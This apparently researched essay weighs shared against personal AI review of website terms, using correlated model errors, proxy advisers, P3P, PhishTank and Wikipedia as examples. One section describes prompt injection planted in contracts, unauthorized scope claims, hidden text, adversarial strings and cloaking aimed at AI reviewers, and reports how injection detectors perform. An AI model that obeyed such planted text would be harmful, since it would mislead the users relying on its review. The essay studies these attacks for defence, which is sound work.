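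This objection matters less than it seems to for someone relying on an assistant. If a clause is so badly written that every assistant misreads it, a million people still get the wrong answer at once. The variance formula depends only on the raw correlation, whatever its cause. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because a different model could help with a blind spot that comes from training, but probably not with a clause that every reader misreads.

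Difficulty doesn't seem to explain everything, either. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, the average correlation between leading models went from 0.465 to 0.467 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But they measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models, which may struggle with different questions.

All these studies used exam questions, forecasts or ratings of AI answers, so the correlation for reading contracts remains unknown, and it probably varies by task. The models and prompts that Aryal and colleagues tested mostly found different contradictions in the same policies, which suggests that assistants overlook different things in a long document. They may be more likely to fail together on a clause with an unusual legal effect if their training data included nothing like it. Cohen and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for programs that sort items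 into two classes. If the training data contain no examples of a rare group, running the same method again on the same data cannot reliably prevent all the resulting programs from failing on that group.

### Asking several reviewers

A common way to reduce errors is to ask several reviewers and accept the majority's answer. If three reviewers each err 10% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong with probability

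3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. For a case in between, suppose the three share a single answer half the time and judge independently the other half. The correlation is then 0.5 and the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, if each is right more often than not and they judge independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is fairly close to deciding whether a clause supports a statement such as "users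 give up the right to sue". Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models had erred independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The test deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so accuracy on plain clauses would probably be higher.

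Using a more varied group helps only up to a point. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and that adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. But the weaker models made more mistakes as well as different ones, and the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just the three leading models from different companies.

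The average correlation doesn't fully determine how well a majority vote will work. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in one group of models, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. The safest way to choose a panel for reviewing contracts would be to test its majority verdicts on clauses that lawyers have already labelled.

Voting can also make a shared verdict more accurate before anyone relies on it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that combining several algorithms into one shared system can work at least as well as giving each decision-maker a different one, though they are unsure how practical this is. If three independent reviewers voted, everyone who relied on Larkfile's verdict would face a 2.8% risk of error instead of 10%. Private users would each need three independent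 readings to get the same protection.

Hedden and Raghavan wrote mainly about hiring, and one of their other arguments doesn't apply to contracts. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. The number of people who misunderstand Larkfile's terms isn't fixed in this way.

### How long an error lasts

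The harm from an error also depends on its time to correction, which is how long people get the wrong answer before they start getting the right one. If a million people look up Larkfile each year, about 2,740 do so each day. A wrong verdict that someone fixes after ten days reaches about 27,400 people. If a widely used assistant makes the same mistake until its maker replaces the model six months later, it could mislead up to 500,000.

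Suppose reviewers misread one clause in 20 and correct every error after ten days. If each error reaches 27,400 people in that time, an average of 1,370 people per clause (5% of 27,400) get a wrong answer over a year. With private assistants that misread clauses just as often and never improve, the average is 50,000. Quick correction can therefore make a much greater difference than a small gain in accuracy.

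But publishing a verdict doesn't ensure that anyone will correct its errors quickly. Someone has to notice the mistake and report it, and a curator has to find time to fix it. ToS;DR has few active curators. The correction then has to reach every copy of the verdict, including those in lists stored by browser extensions. It also can't help the photographer who has already uploaded a client's pictures unless someone knows whom to notify.

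A private error may never be discovered. The parent has no reason to doubt a fluent explanation of the arbitration clause until there is a dispute, perhaps years later. Even if the parent points out the mistake, the assistant may correct itself only in that conversation. Other users will keep getting the wrong answer unless the assistant's maker hears about the problem and changes the model.

Errors that many users share do more damage before anyone discovers them, but they can also be easier to find. A researcher who tests a popular assistant on Larkfile's terms and finds that it always misreads one clause has found a problem affecting all its users. If 50,000 people instead got unrelated wrong answers, there would be no single fault to report. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when hiring depends on one algorithm instead of many.

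### When the assistant has already seen the verdict

People may try to check a shared verdict by asking their own assistant. This works only if the assistant assesses the document itself. If it repeats what it finds on ToS;DR's page about Larkfile through a web search, the parent has received the same opinion twice. The same problem can occur, and is harder to notice, if the model learned the verdict during training.

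Suppose a shared verdict on a yes-or-no question has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an assistant that reads the terms for itself is wrong 10% of the time. If the assistant works independently and agrees with the verdict, the chance that the verdict is wrong falls to about 0.6%. If the assistant always copies the verdict, their agreement adds no information and the chance stays at 5%. If it copies the verdict half the time, the chance is about 3% when they agree.

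Some links of this kind already exist. Dodge's models and PRISMe's smileys both draw on ToS;DR's data, so neither system is a wholly independent check on ToS;DR's judgments, although they don't simply copy its verdicts.

Asking a second assistant to check the first one's answer doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues had leading models grade other models' answers, then compared the grades with the correct answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. The effect tended to be strongest for models from the grader's own company. A better check is to have the assistant read the terms and quote the relevant clause before it sees the published verdict. This prevents direct copying but cannot remove whatever the model learned in training.

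### The example of shareholder voting

Large investors have relied on shared verdicts for decades. Shareholders vote each year on directors, executives' pay and proposals from other shareholders. Fund managers may own shares in thousands of companies, so many managers buy research and voting recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. Two of these firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the market, according to Rose, a law professor at Ohio State University. Their recommendations are shared verdicts but not a commons, since clients pay for them.

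Many funds follow proxy advisers' recommendations closely. Placenti (2018), in *Are Proxy Advisors Really a Problem*, reports that 175 fund managers, with more than $5 trillion between them, had voted with ISS 95% of the time, and that 82 of them had done so 99% of the time. Rose found that 114 institutional investors voted in lockstep with one of the two advisers in 2020.

Investors who vote the way a proxy adviser recommends aren't necessarily copying it. Alliance Advisors, a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes, found that investors who used only ISS also voted largely in line with Glass Lewis. Proxy advisers consult investors when they write their policies, so their recommendations may partly reflect what investors already think.

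The way votes are cast provides stronger evidence. Advisers' software can fill in a client's votes and submit them automatically unless the client intervenes. Some funds also openly adopt a policy of following an adviser. Rose found 33 investors that began voting in lockstep in 2020, three quarters of them expressly. At least some funds therefore vote automatically, but the 95% figure can't show how many.

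Automatic voting leaves little time to correct a mistake. Placenti describes a survey in which 35 companies reported 93 recommendations that went against their boards. In 2017, investors cast an average of 19.3% of the total vote in line with such a recommendation within three business days of ISS publishing it. Every company said it needed at least three business days to reach shareholders with a response, and by then many of the votes were already in.

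The American Council for Capital Formation, a business group that has criticised proxy advisers, commissioned Placenti's paper. The paper's survey was small and not random. The paper also counts 90 claims of factual or analytical errors that companies made in official filings between 2016 and September 2018. Those companies wanted different recommendations, so their claims don't establish how often the advisers were wrong. But the claims show that a shared verdict can influence a decision before a correction arrives, even when its critics are well informed and have every reason to complain.

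In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm decided to stop using proxy advisers in the United States, according to an internal memo described by Reuters in *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). The bank called this an industry first. It manages more than $7 trillion for clients, according to *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026). Private Banker International reported that an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers.

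The change was smaller than it may sound, because JPMorgan had already said it would stop using advisers' recommendations and rely on its own staff, according to the advocacy group NLPC, which cited a report in The Wall Street Journal. The new step was to give up the advisers' remaining services. Proxy IQ gives JPMorgan its own reading of each company, but that one reading can still influence votes on behalf of a great many clients.

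So far, AI tools have had little visible effect on voting. *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz, 2026) found results roughly in line with recent years. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues) looked at large American companies in the first half of 2026, after JPMorgan and Wells Fargo had adopted such tools. Executive pay plans that ISS opposed received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, compared with 26 points less in 2025. For directors, the gap narrowed slightly. These gaps don't measure ISS's influence exactly, because investors may dislike the same pay plans for their own reasons.

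An AI tool can also still depend on the adviser it replaces. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) had a Llama model recommend votes on past shareholder proposals. It agreed with ISS on 71.7% when given only the two sides' arguments, and on 75% when also given ISS's published guidelines. The model was more likely to support a proposal that ISS opposed when the company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant. This may be a sign of lobbying, though the researchers caution that their data don't establish the cause. An assistant that uses a reviewer's criteria can therefore check whether the reviewer applied them consistently, but not whether the criteria are good. The same would be true of an assistant that graded Larkfile by ToS;DR's rules.

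Moving the work in-house also makes errors harder for outsiders to correct. When ISS opposes a board, the company can find out and file a public reply, though the reply often comes too late. A company is unlikely to see what a fund's own software recommends to its portfolio managers, so it may have no chance to point out a mistake before the vote.

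## Attacks written into the document

The errors described so far were accidents, but a company can also write its contract so that machines misread it. Personal review has no central database to poison, but it is still vulnerable because everyone's assistant reads the same contract. If Larkfile puts a misleading passage in its terms, the passage reaches a million private conversations without further effort.

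Arbel and Becher warned in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) that sophisticated companies could exploit the hard-to-inspect models behind smart readers. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they worried that such attacks could distort scores as well as explanations of contracts. In The Regulatory Review, Arbel and Becher added that the legal system is poorly equipped to detect or deter this kind of manipulation.

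### Instructions to the reviewing system

Prompt injection is text placed in a document to steer the AI system that reads it. A language model receives the user's request and the contract together, so it may follow an instruction in the contract as if it came from the user. A crude injection is a direct command to ignore earlier instructions and give a particular answer. Others imitate a system message or a leftover note between lawyers. Some read like an ordinary clause in which the parties agree on what any automated reviewer will report.

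Developers can screen documents with a guard, a small model that scores text for signs of injection. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who all work for the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested eleven guards on contracts. They used 683 commercial contracts from a working review service and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator.

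The researchers first ran the guards on the unaltered contracts to count false alarms. The worst guard flagged 631 of the 683 commercial contracts (92%), and two guards flagged all 510 public ones. They then planted nine instructions in 60 contracts from each collection and compared each contract's score before and after. As a control, they repeated this with two harmless insertions: a standard clause about notices, and a request that AI reviewers mention the contract's date.

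The table shows three of the guards: a simple text filter and two language models. The last two columns show roughly how often an insertion made a commercial contract look more suspicious. Chance would give 50%.

| Detector | False alarms, commercial | False alarms, public | Higher score after an attack | Higher score after a harmless insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 68% | 35% |
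| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 90% | 83% |
| Prompt Guard 2-22M | 0% | 0% | 51% | 55% |
| Five-rule text filter | 0.3% | 0% | No score | No score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 98% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 64% |

The Horizon Labs guard, which was trained on injections in documents, had the best attack score of the eleven guards. But it reacted almost as often to harmless insertions, so it was mostly detecting added text. Prompt Guard 2-22M flagged almost nothing, so it raised no false alarms.

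The text filter checks for only five patterns of stock phrases. It caught two of the nine attacks, but no guard both caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

The guards seem to react more to familiar phrases than to the actual request in a sentence. In a test with 504 sentences, adding the best-known phrase for overriding instructions sharply raised the scores of every guard whose scores had room to rise. Seven of the eleven guards gave lower scores to sentences openly addressed to an AI system, although such sentences deserve more suspicion. Attacks were also harder to detect inside a contract. One guard recognised three of the four blunter attacks when tested on them alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained them.

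The two language models did far better. The researchers prompted each to consider whom a passage was aimed at and what effect it would have. Haiku, the cheaper model, flagged the harmless request for the contract's date 80% of the time, but Opus did not. When Opus checked only the passages that Haiku had flagged, the pair avoided these mistakes and caught 90% of the attacks, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. Newer models have since replaced both.

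The models' false-alarm rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Haiku's rates correspond to one and three contracts out of 60, but not to any whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510, so the researchers probably ran the language models on only 60 unaltered contracts from each collection. Even a model with no false alarms in 60 contracts could have a true rate as high as 5%.

The study measured whether detectors noticed the planted text, not whether the text would have changed a reviewer's answer. It covered only American business contracts in English. Heimann and colleagues planted their own attacks because they found few documented cases outside experiments. Ivo AI may benefit from a finding that ready-made guards fail. However, the researchers published their planted texts and used a public collection, so others can repeat much of the work.

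A human curator would probably notice a clause that tells AI systems what to report, so a shared verdict that a person has checked is less exposed to this attack than a personal AI review. A cached AI answer that nobody has checked doesn't have this advantage.

### Unauthorized scope claims

A contract can also mislead a reviewer without instructing it. Heimann and colleagues use the term "unauthorized scope claim" for a statement that a question has already been settled or lies outside the review. For example, a contract might say that lawyers for both sides have approved certain provisions, or that those provisions are in a separate document. Larkfile could claim that an independent expert had reviewed its use of photos, in the hope that an assistant would accept this and skip the training clause.

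None of the guards could detect these claims. They are hard to recognise because honest contracts contain similar statements. For example, two companies may really have put some terms in a separate letter. The language models caught some, and Haiku caught more than Opus, so Opus may discard some correct alarms if it is used to check Haiku's.

A simpler attack is to put a false statement in the document. The researchers propose checking each answer against the passage it cites. This catches answers that the passage doesn't support, but not answers that accurately repeat a false passage. A false statement in a contract can create legal risk for the company, though. If Larkfile writes that it never trains AI on photos, a court might treat the sentence as a promise.

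### Text that people cannot see

A drafter can hide text from people by matching its colour to the background, making it tiny or placing it beyond the edge of the page. Software that extracts the document's text may still pick it up. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found hidden instructions in real CVs, academic papers, theses and web pages. Almost all of those in CVs were instructions for an AI system to recommend the candidate or do something similar.

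*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening software. More than 90% of these insertions gave no instructions and only added material such as extra skills or invented experience. In a contract, the equivalent might be a hidden sentence such as "Larkfile deletes every photo after 30 days."

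Companies may be less tempted than job applicants to try this. An applicant sends a CV privately to a few employers, but Larkfile would publish the evidence on its own website, where Open Terms Archive might save a copy.

Murray's program looks for passages that resemble instructions to an AI system, then checks whether a person could see them. It makes an image of that part of the page, reads the image with character-recognition software and compares the result with the extracted text. It found the hidden prompts in all 26 test documents, and its false-alarm rate on real documents was about 0.09%. But it would probably miss the sentence about deleting photos, because it doesn't resemble an instruction.

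Another defence is to keep the document's text separate from the instructions given to the model. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) found that this stopped every attack in tests on artificial CVs, while filtering alone let 16.7% succeed. Separation should help less against a hidden false statement, which can mislead the model without containing an instruction.

Hidden text can't mislead someone who reads the page as displayed. ToS;DR's volunteers are less protected because they work from the crawler's copy, where a hidden sentence could look like any other. An assistant in the user's browser could avoid the problem by reading an image of the page, so personal review isn't necessarily more vulnerable than shared review.

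### Drafting for a model's weak points

A drafter who knows which wording a model misreads can mislead it without hidden text or instructions. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, using a small language model they had fine-tuned on CLAUDETTE's labelled clauses. They used the model's internal calculations to search for short strings that made it classify unfair clauses as fair. Inserting one eight-token string cut the model's accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%.

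The search looks for strings that work in any clause, so one person could find a string and pass it to other drafters. The strongest strings were often gibberish. Nineteen volunteers picked the altered sentence out of four more than 90% of the time when the string contained obvious word fragments.

Xu and colleagues then added words that were typical of fair clauses in the training data. Adding eight of them cut accuracy to about 60%, and finding them required no access to the model. Projects that publish their data and code, as ToS;DR does, may therefore make their tools easier to fool. The model tested is old, and the same words may not fool a current one.

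A drafter could also exploit weaknesses that ordinary tests have revealed. Larkfile could put a reassuring sentence where a search for "AI training" would find it, and the actual licence many sections later under a dull heading. A tool that retrieves only a few passages for each question could miss the licence, and PRISMe's rebuilt chat retrieved at most four. It would be hard to prove that Larkfile did this on purpose, because many honest contracts are just as badly organised.

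Larkfile could also test drafts on the three most popular assistants and keep rewriting until all three gave favourable answers. Separate personal reviews offer little protection against this, because a few assistants serve most users. Larkfile could test a draft on ToS;DR's published software too, but it could not know in advance what a human reviewer would notice.

### Cloaking

Cloaking means showing a reviewer or crawler a different text from the one ordinary users see. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how websites tell visitors apart. A site can check the name a program gives when it requests a page, whether its internet address belongs to a data centre, and whether it runs the page's scripts. Larkfile could use these signals to send ToS;DR's crawler a version without the training clause. Volunteers acting in good faith would then approve a good grade for terms that no customer had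 accepted.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) distinguishes four forms of cloaking: refusing to show the page, leaving out part of it, replacing it, and adding extra text. A refusal is weak evidence of deceit, because many sites turn away all automated visitors. Researchers have long measured cloaking by comparing a crawler's copy of a page with a browser's copy.

A shared project can do the same with copies of Larkfile's terms fetched from home connections in several countries. Someone would then have to examine the differences, since a company may have legitimate reasons to vary its terms by country. If the published verdict includes a hash of the text, a user's software can also detect that the user received a different text.

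Personal review has its clearest advantage against cloaking, because an assistant that reads the page already open in the photographer's browser sees the terms Larkfile served to the photographer. This advantage is lost if the assistant fetches the page through its maker's servers, which Larkfile may recognise as easily as ToS;DR's crawler.

### P3P, an earlier machine reader

Companies have misled automated privacy tools before. In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. Websites described their data practices in standard codes, and each browser compared the codes with the visitor's settings. This was an early form of per-user review, except that the browser read the company's own summary instead of the policy.

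Microsoft's Internet Explorer used a compact version of P3P to decide whether to accept cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. By default, it blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came with no codes or with codes for unacceptable practices. But it ignored codes it didn't recognise, so a declaration made entirely of invented codes would pass.

This weakness was public before the standard was final. In December 2001, Cranor (2001), who chaired the P3P working group, objected to a lawyer's suggestion that websites add a dummy code disavowing the promises made in all their other codes. Internet Explorer would ignore the dummy code and accept the sites' cookies.

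*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined compact declarations from 33,139 websites and found errors in those of 11,176 sites (34%). These included 21 of the 100 most visited sites and 134 sites that held TRUSTe's privacy seal. Internet Explorer's default settings did not block cookies for 98% of the faulty declarations. Amazon's declaration consisted of a single made-up code. Another 2,756 sites all used one invalid string, which Microsoft's support website had recommended as a workaround for a cookie problem.

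Even a valid declaration could be false. The researchers found 4,360 sites using an error-free string that a technical blog had recommended for getting cookies past the browser. Of the 30 sites they examined, 15 had no privacy policy they could find, and the other 15 had policies that didn't properly match the codes in the string.

Some of the errors were typos or misunderstandings, and six hosting domains accounted for about 40% of the faulty declarations. Counting each domain once reduces the error rate from 34% to 24%. Even so, Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors seemed to come from website managers who wanted to avoid cookie blocking and did not consider whether their declarations were accurate.

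Companies faced little punishment. Cranor (2012), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, found no public enforcement action over P3P as of June 2012, although users had sued Amazon, Facebook and Google. After the 2010 study, Facebook replaced its codes with a sentence saying that it had no P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted that too. Cranor wrote that P3P had become "a useless standard" with nobody enforcing accuracy.

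An AI assistant reads the contract itself, so a company can't satisfy it with a meaningless code. But separate AI reviews can still share a weakness, as the P3P checks did. Every copy of the browser applied the same faulty check, and website managers learned from support pages and blogs how to pass it. Users had little chance of noticing, and the scale of the problem became clear only when researchers compared thousands of sites.

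### How exposed each kind of review is

A shared verdict is a valuable target. Suppose an accurate warning about the training clause would make 50,000 of Larkfile's million customers leave, costing the company $10 a year for each. If every customer relied on one verdict, corrupting it would save Larkfile $500,000 a year. If customers were divided equally among three assistants and only one could be fooled, the same attack would save about $167,000 a year, which is still enough reason to add a sentence to the contract.

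The same concentration makes a shared verdict easier to defend, because its users can share the work of careful human checking and of comparing copies from many places. A project as short of reviewers as ToS;DR may not be able to do either. But if it does catch an attack, it can publish the passage and warn everyone.

When someone has an AI assistant review a policy or contract, usually no human helps the assistant detect an attack in the text. The assistant's maker can screen documents for all its users, but an attack that gets past the screening may work on all of them. A user whose assistant does detect an attack may never tell anyone else.

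Personal review is still the better defence against terms that a company shows to only a few people. If Larkfile showed the training clause only to customers with business accounts, copies fetched by outsiders would not contain it, and the photographer's assistant might be the only reviewer to see it.

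## Poisoning a shared database, and what Wikipedia shows

An attacker who can't fool a reviewer could still poison the database of verdicts with false entries. The company under review has the clearest motive, but a rival might want to lower the company's grade, and vandals may add false entries for fun.

The table lists six ways to leave Larkfile with a grade it doesn't deserve.

| Route | How it could work | Main obstacle at ToS;DR |
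|---|---|---|
| False submissions | A volunteer attaches a flattering case to a clause that doesn't support it | A curator compares the quotation with the case |
| Many fake accounts | One person submits points under 20 names, so they look like separate findings | A curator still has to approve each point |
| A captured or bribed curator | Someone with approval rights passes false points or declines true ones | Rules on conflicts of interest |
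| Stolen credentials | An intruder logs in as a curator | Password security |
| Pressure from the company | Larkfile threatens to sue, or offers money | A public list of sponsors |
| A change of terms after a good grade | Larkfile drops its training clause, waits for a better grade and puts the clause back | Dated copies in Open Terms Archive |

Larkfile can make a correct verdict outdated without any false entry by restoring the clause after curators approve the verdict. Open Terms Archive might record the change within hours, but the old grade would stay until a curator looked at the new text.

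Money can also create pressure without a bribe, as the history of paid privacy seals suggests. ToS;DR accepts sponsorship from companies with their own terms, such as Atlassian and, in the past, DuckDuckGo. It says sponsors don't influence its ratings. It also publishes a list of its sponsors since mid-2024, so anyone who doubts a sponsor's grade can check the points behind it.

### How few points change a grade

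The table applies ToS;DR's grading rule to several attacks on Larkfile's C, assuming a curator lets them through.

| Attack | Good | Bad | Blockers | Balance | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 | C |
| Add four false good points | 16 | 8 | 1 | 5 | B |
| Add five false bad points | 12 | 13 | 1 | −4 | D |
| Add two false blockers | 12 | 8 | 3 | −5 | D |
| Add four false blockers | 12 | 8 | 5 | −11 | E |
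| Re-rate the blocker's case as good | 13 | 8 | 0 | 5 | B |

A rival could lower Larkfile's grade to a D with five false bad points or two false blockers. Four false good points would raise it to a B, but no number of them could raise it to an A while Larkfile has any bad points.

In the final attack in the table, a curator could change a case's rating from blocker to good without adding any points, since curators can both review points and edit cases. The change would affect every service with a point under that case, which makes the attack more powerful but also easier to notice.

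### What curators can catch

A curator who reads a point's quotation should notice if it doesn't support the case. Points that are true but selective are a harder problem. An employee of Larkfile could search its terms for four harmless promises and submit only those. Each point would deserve approval, and together they would raise the grade.

The defence against this is to review the whole document, which takes much longer than checking quotations. ToS;DR's *Welcome, New Curator!* also forbids curators from approving only the points that would bring a service to a particular rating. The penalty is demotion, or deletion of the account in severe cases. Curators who review points from their own alternate accounts also lose their accounts. The usual response to an undisclosed conflict of interest is milder, starting with a warning. Staff can enforce these rules only if they learn of a violation,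 and a curator paid by Larkfile is unlikely to disclose the payment.

A dishonest curator could also damage DocBot, the tool that suggests points. Under the same guidance, curators should decline DocBot's points only if they are outright wrong, because each refusal trains later versions to avoid similar quotations. Someone who kept declining correct points about arbitration could make DocBot worse at finding arbitration clauses in every company's terms. Removing the curator would not undo this unless the developers also removed the bad refusals from the training data.

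Recruiting more curators would help with the backlog but would give attackers more people to bribe or impersonate. Suppose a project has ten curators, each with a 2% chance of being dishonest or losing control of their account. If any one of them can approve a point, the chance that an attacker can get one approved is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If two must approve it, the chance falls to 1.6%. Both figures assume the risks are independent, which would not hold if everyone's passwords leaked at once. Requiring two approvals would also double the work for a project that already has too few curators.

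### Stolen passwords and the ToS;DR breach

On 28 July 2026, ToS;DR discovered that its contributors' data had been public since 2018, when a developer accidentally uploaded a copy of the production database to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The file remained in an abandoned branch of the project's code until ToS;DR used Anthropic's Claude to scan the code for security problems. The file contained the email addresses, IP addresses and password hashes of 370 contributors.

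Someone who has the hash of a contributor's password can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. This works best on short or common passwords, and a correctly guessed password might also open the contributor's accounts elsewhere.

ToS;DR reset the affected passwords and told the Dutch data protection authority the next day. Removing the file took longer because other people had copied the project. GitHub removed those copies by 15 August, but its standard notices to the copies' owners included the file's name and location. The original remained in GitHub's cache until 17 August, when ToS;DR made the repository private. ToS;DR's documentation links to that repository for the current grading code, so outsiders can't check the code there while it stays private.

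ToS;DR reported no altered grades and said its systems were not affected. But it couldn't determine who had seen the file, and in its account of the breach it didn't mention checking old points for signs of tampering. An intruder who had guessed a curator's password could have approved points that looked like the curator's ordinary work.

Something similar has happened on Wikipedia. The Signpost's *Compromise of two administrator accounts prompts security review* (2015) describes how a hacker used passwords leaked from other websites to get into the accounts of two administrators, who have special powers such as blocking other users. The hacker did no damage beyond using the accounts to request that Wikipedia remove their powers. According to the hacker, most of the leaked passwords were strong, but that gave little protection to people who had reused them on Wikipedia.

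Leaks like these continue. According to Have I Been Pwned's *Fanlore Data Breach*, an intruder exposed 145,000 email addresses, along with usernames and password hashes, in August 2026 from Fanlore, a wiki run by the Organization for Transformative Works. Any ToS;DR curator who used the same password on both sites would be at risk, even if ToS;DR protected its own copy well.

### PhishTank and the limits of voting

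A project could let a crowd vote on each verdict instead of relying on a few curators. PhishTank does this for phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal people's passwords. Volunteers submit suspicious web addresses and vote on whether each is a phishing site. Security software can use the results.

Moore and Clayton's *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* examined 200,908 addresses that people submitted between February and September 2007. Voting finished on 176,366 of them. In total, 3,798 people cast 881,511 votes, but 25 moderators cast 74% of those votes.

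Participation followed a power law, a pattern in which a few people do vastly more than everyone else. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share who cast more than x votes was roughly

(x / 30)^−0.646

By this formula, about 5% of them cast more than 3,000 votes and 1% cast more than 30,000. The usual argument for crowds, that many honest people outweigh one bad one, is much weaker if a single account can cast as many votes as hundreds of others. But concentrated voting doesn't necessarily mean poor work. *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* (Chia and Knapskog, 2012) found a similarly skewed pattern at Web of Trust, whose users rate websites, yet Web of Trust identified more bad sites than three automated services did.

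PhishTank's decisions were mostly accurate. Voters rejected only 3% of submissions, and most of the rejected ones seemed to be honest mistakes. Moore and Clayton found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed. In 39 of them, voters had labelled a legitimate site, such as eBay's main site, as phishing. Twelve of the 42 decisions had been unanimous. They found these only by checking the same records repeatedly, because PhishTank replaced old decisions without keeping a public history. The count would not include mistakes that nobody disputed.

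New users made far more mistakes. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2% from the most active group. The 161 users who disagreed with others on most of their votes voted on the same addresses as one another almost 90 times as often as expected by chance. Moore and Clayton thought it more likely that well-meaning people were making the same mistakes than that they were conspiring. A crowd of volunteers can therefore make correlated errors too.

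The researchers didn't find an actual attack on the voting. They worked out how one could succeed and why simple defences would fail:

- **Limit how much each person can do.** This would stop the volunteers who do most of the work, while an attacker could register more accounts.
- **Trust only people with a good record.** Since 97% of submissions really were phishing sites, an attacker could build a good record by voting "yes" every time.
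- **Ban people after a set number of mistakes.** The most active submitter also had the most rejected submissions, 578.
- **Ban people with a high error rate.** Excluding everyone with more than 5% of their submissions rejected would remove 44% of submitters and 8,433 genuine phishing reports.

A patient attacker could build a good record on ToS;DR in much the same way. Arbitration clauses are common and easy to recognise, so the attacker could submit dozens of correct points about them and then a false one about Larkfile's training clause. So a record of correct points on easy clauses is weak evidence that a person can be trusted with a difficult or valuable verdict.

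Moore and Clayton suggested that PhishTank could ignore the crowd and rely on its moderators if it suspected an attack. ToS;DR already relies on its curators, so when only one person is consistently reviewing points, it has no larger trusted group to fall back on.

### How quickly Wikipedia repairs damage

Wikipedia has the largest record of attacks on an open commons. Its editors mostly repair bad changes after they appear, while ToS;DR tries to stop them beforehand.

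Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, measured how many readers saw damaged articles between September 2002 and October 2006. The old records of page views no longer existed, so they estimated an article's daily views at an earlier time *t* from its views in April 2007:

r(t) = r(now) × [R(t) / R(now)] × [Z(now) / Z(t)]

Here r is the article's daily views, R is the daily views of all Wikipedia articles and Z is the number of articles. For example, an article with 1,000 views a day in April 2007 would have had about 298 in June 2004. The method assumes that each article's popularity relative to the others stays about the same.

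To find damage, the researchers looked for edits that restored an exact earlier version and had a comment suggesting that the editor was repairing vandalism. They also counted repairs by certain automated tools. Three people judged a sample of 676 reverted versions to test this method. By their judgment, 77% of the versions it had marked as damaged were damaged, and it had found 62% of all the damaged versions in the sample.

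The researchers estimated that 188 million of 51 billion page views, or 0.37%, showed a damaged article. The rate rose to 0.67% by the final month, although it had stopped growing rapidly after vandalism-repair programs came into wide use in 2006. Editors fixed 42% of the roughly 2.1 million incidents within an estimated one view, but 11% lasted for more than 100 views, and 1,260 incidents for more than 10,000.

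Popularity didn't guarantee a quick repair, because a large audience may not include anyone willing to fix the article. Someone deleted the entire text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours while about 120,000 people viewed it. People edited that article only once every 19 days on average, and across Wikipedia the researchers found essentially no correlation between views and edits.

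The kind of damage matters even more for a database of verdicts. In a sample of 308 incidents, 53% included nonsense and 28% something offensive, which any reader could recognise. Only 20% included false information. Priedhorsky and colleagues considered this perhaps the most harmful kind because readers usually visit a page to learn about a subject they don't know. Their three judges also had trouble identifying it. When at least two saw false information, all three agreed only 45% of the time, compared with 66% for nonsense. The study could not count errors that nobody had repaired, so its figures are least reliable for convincing lies.

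### Hoaxes that get past the first check

Some people write whole Wikipedia articles about things that don't exist. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 of these hoaxes that editors had flagged and deleted. Since November 2007, trusted editors have checked each new article in a process called patrol, which resembles a ToS;DR curator's review of a new point.

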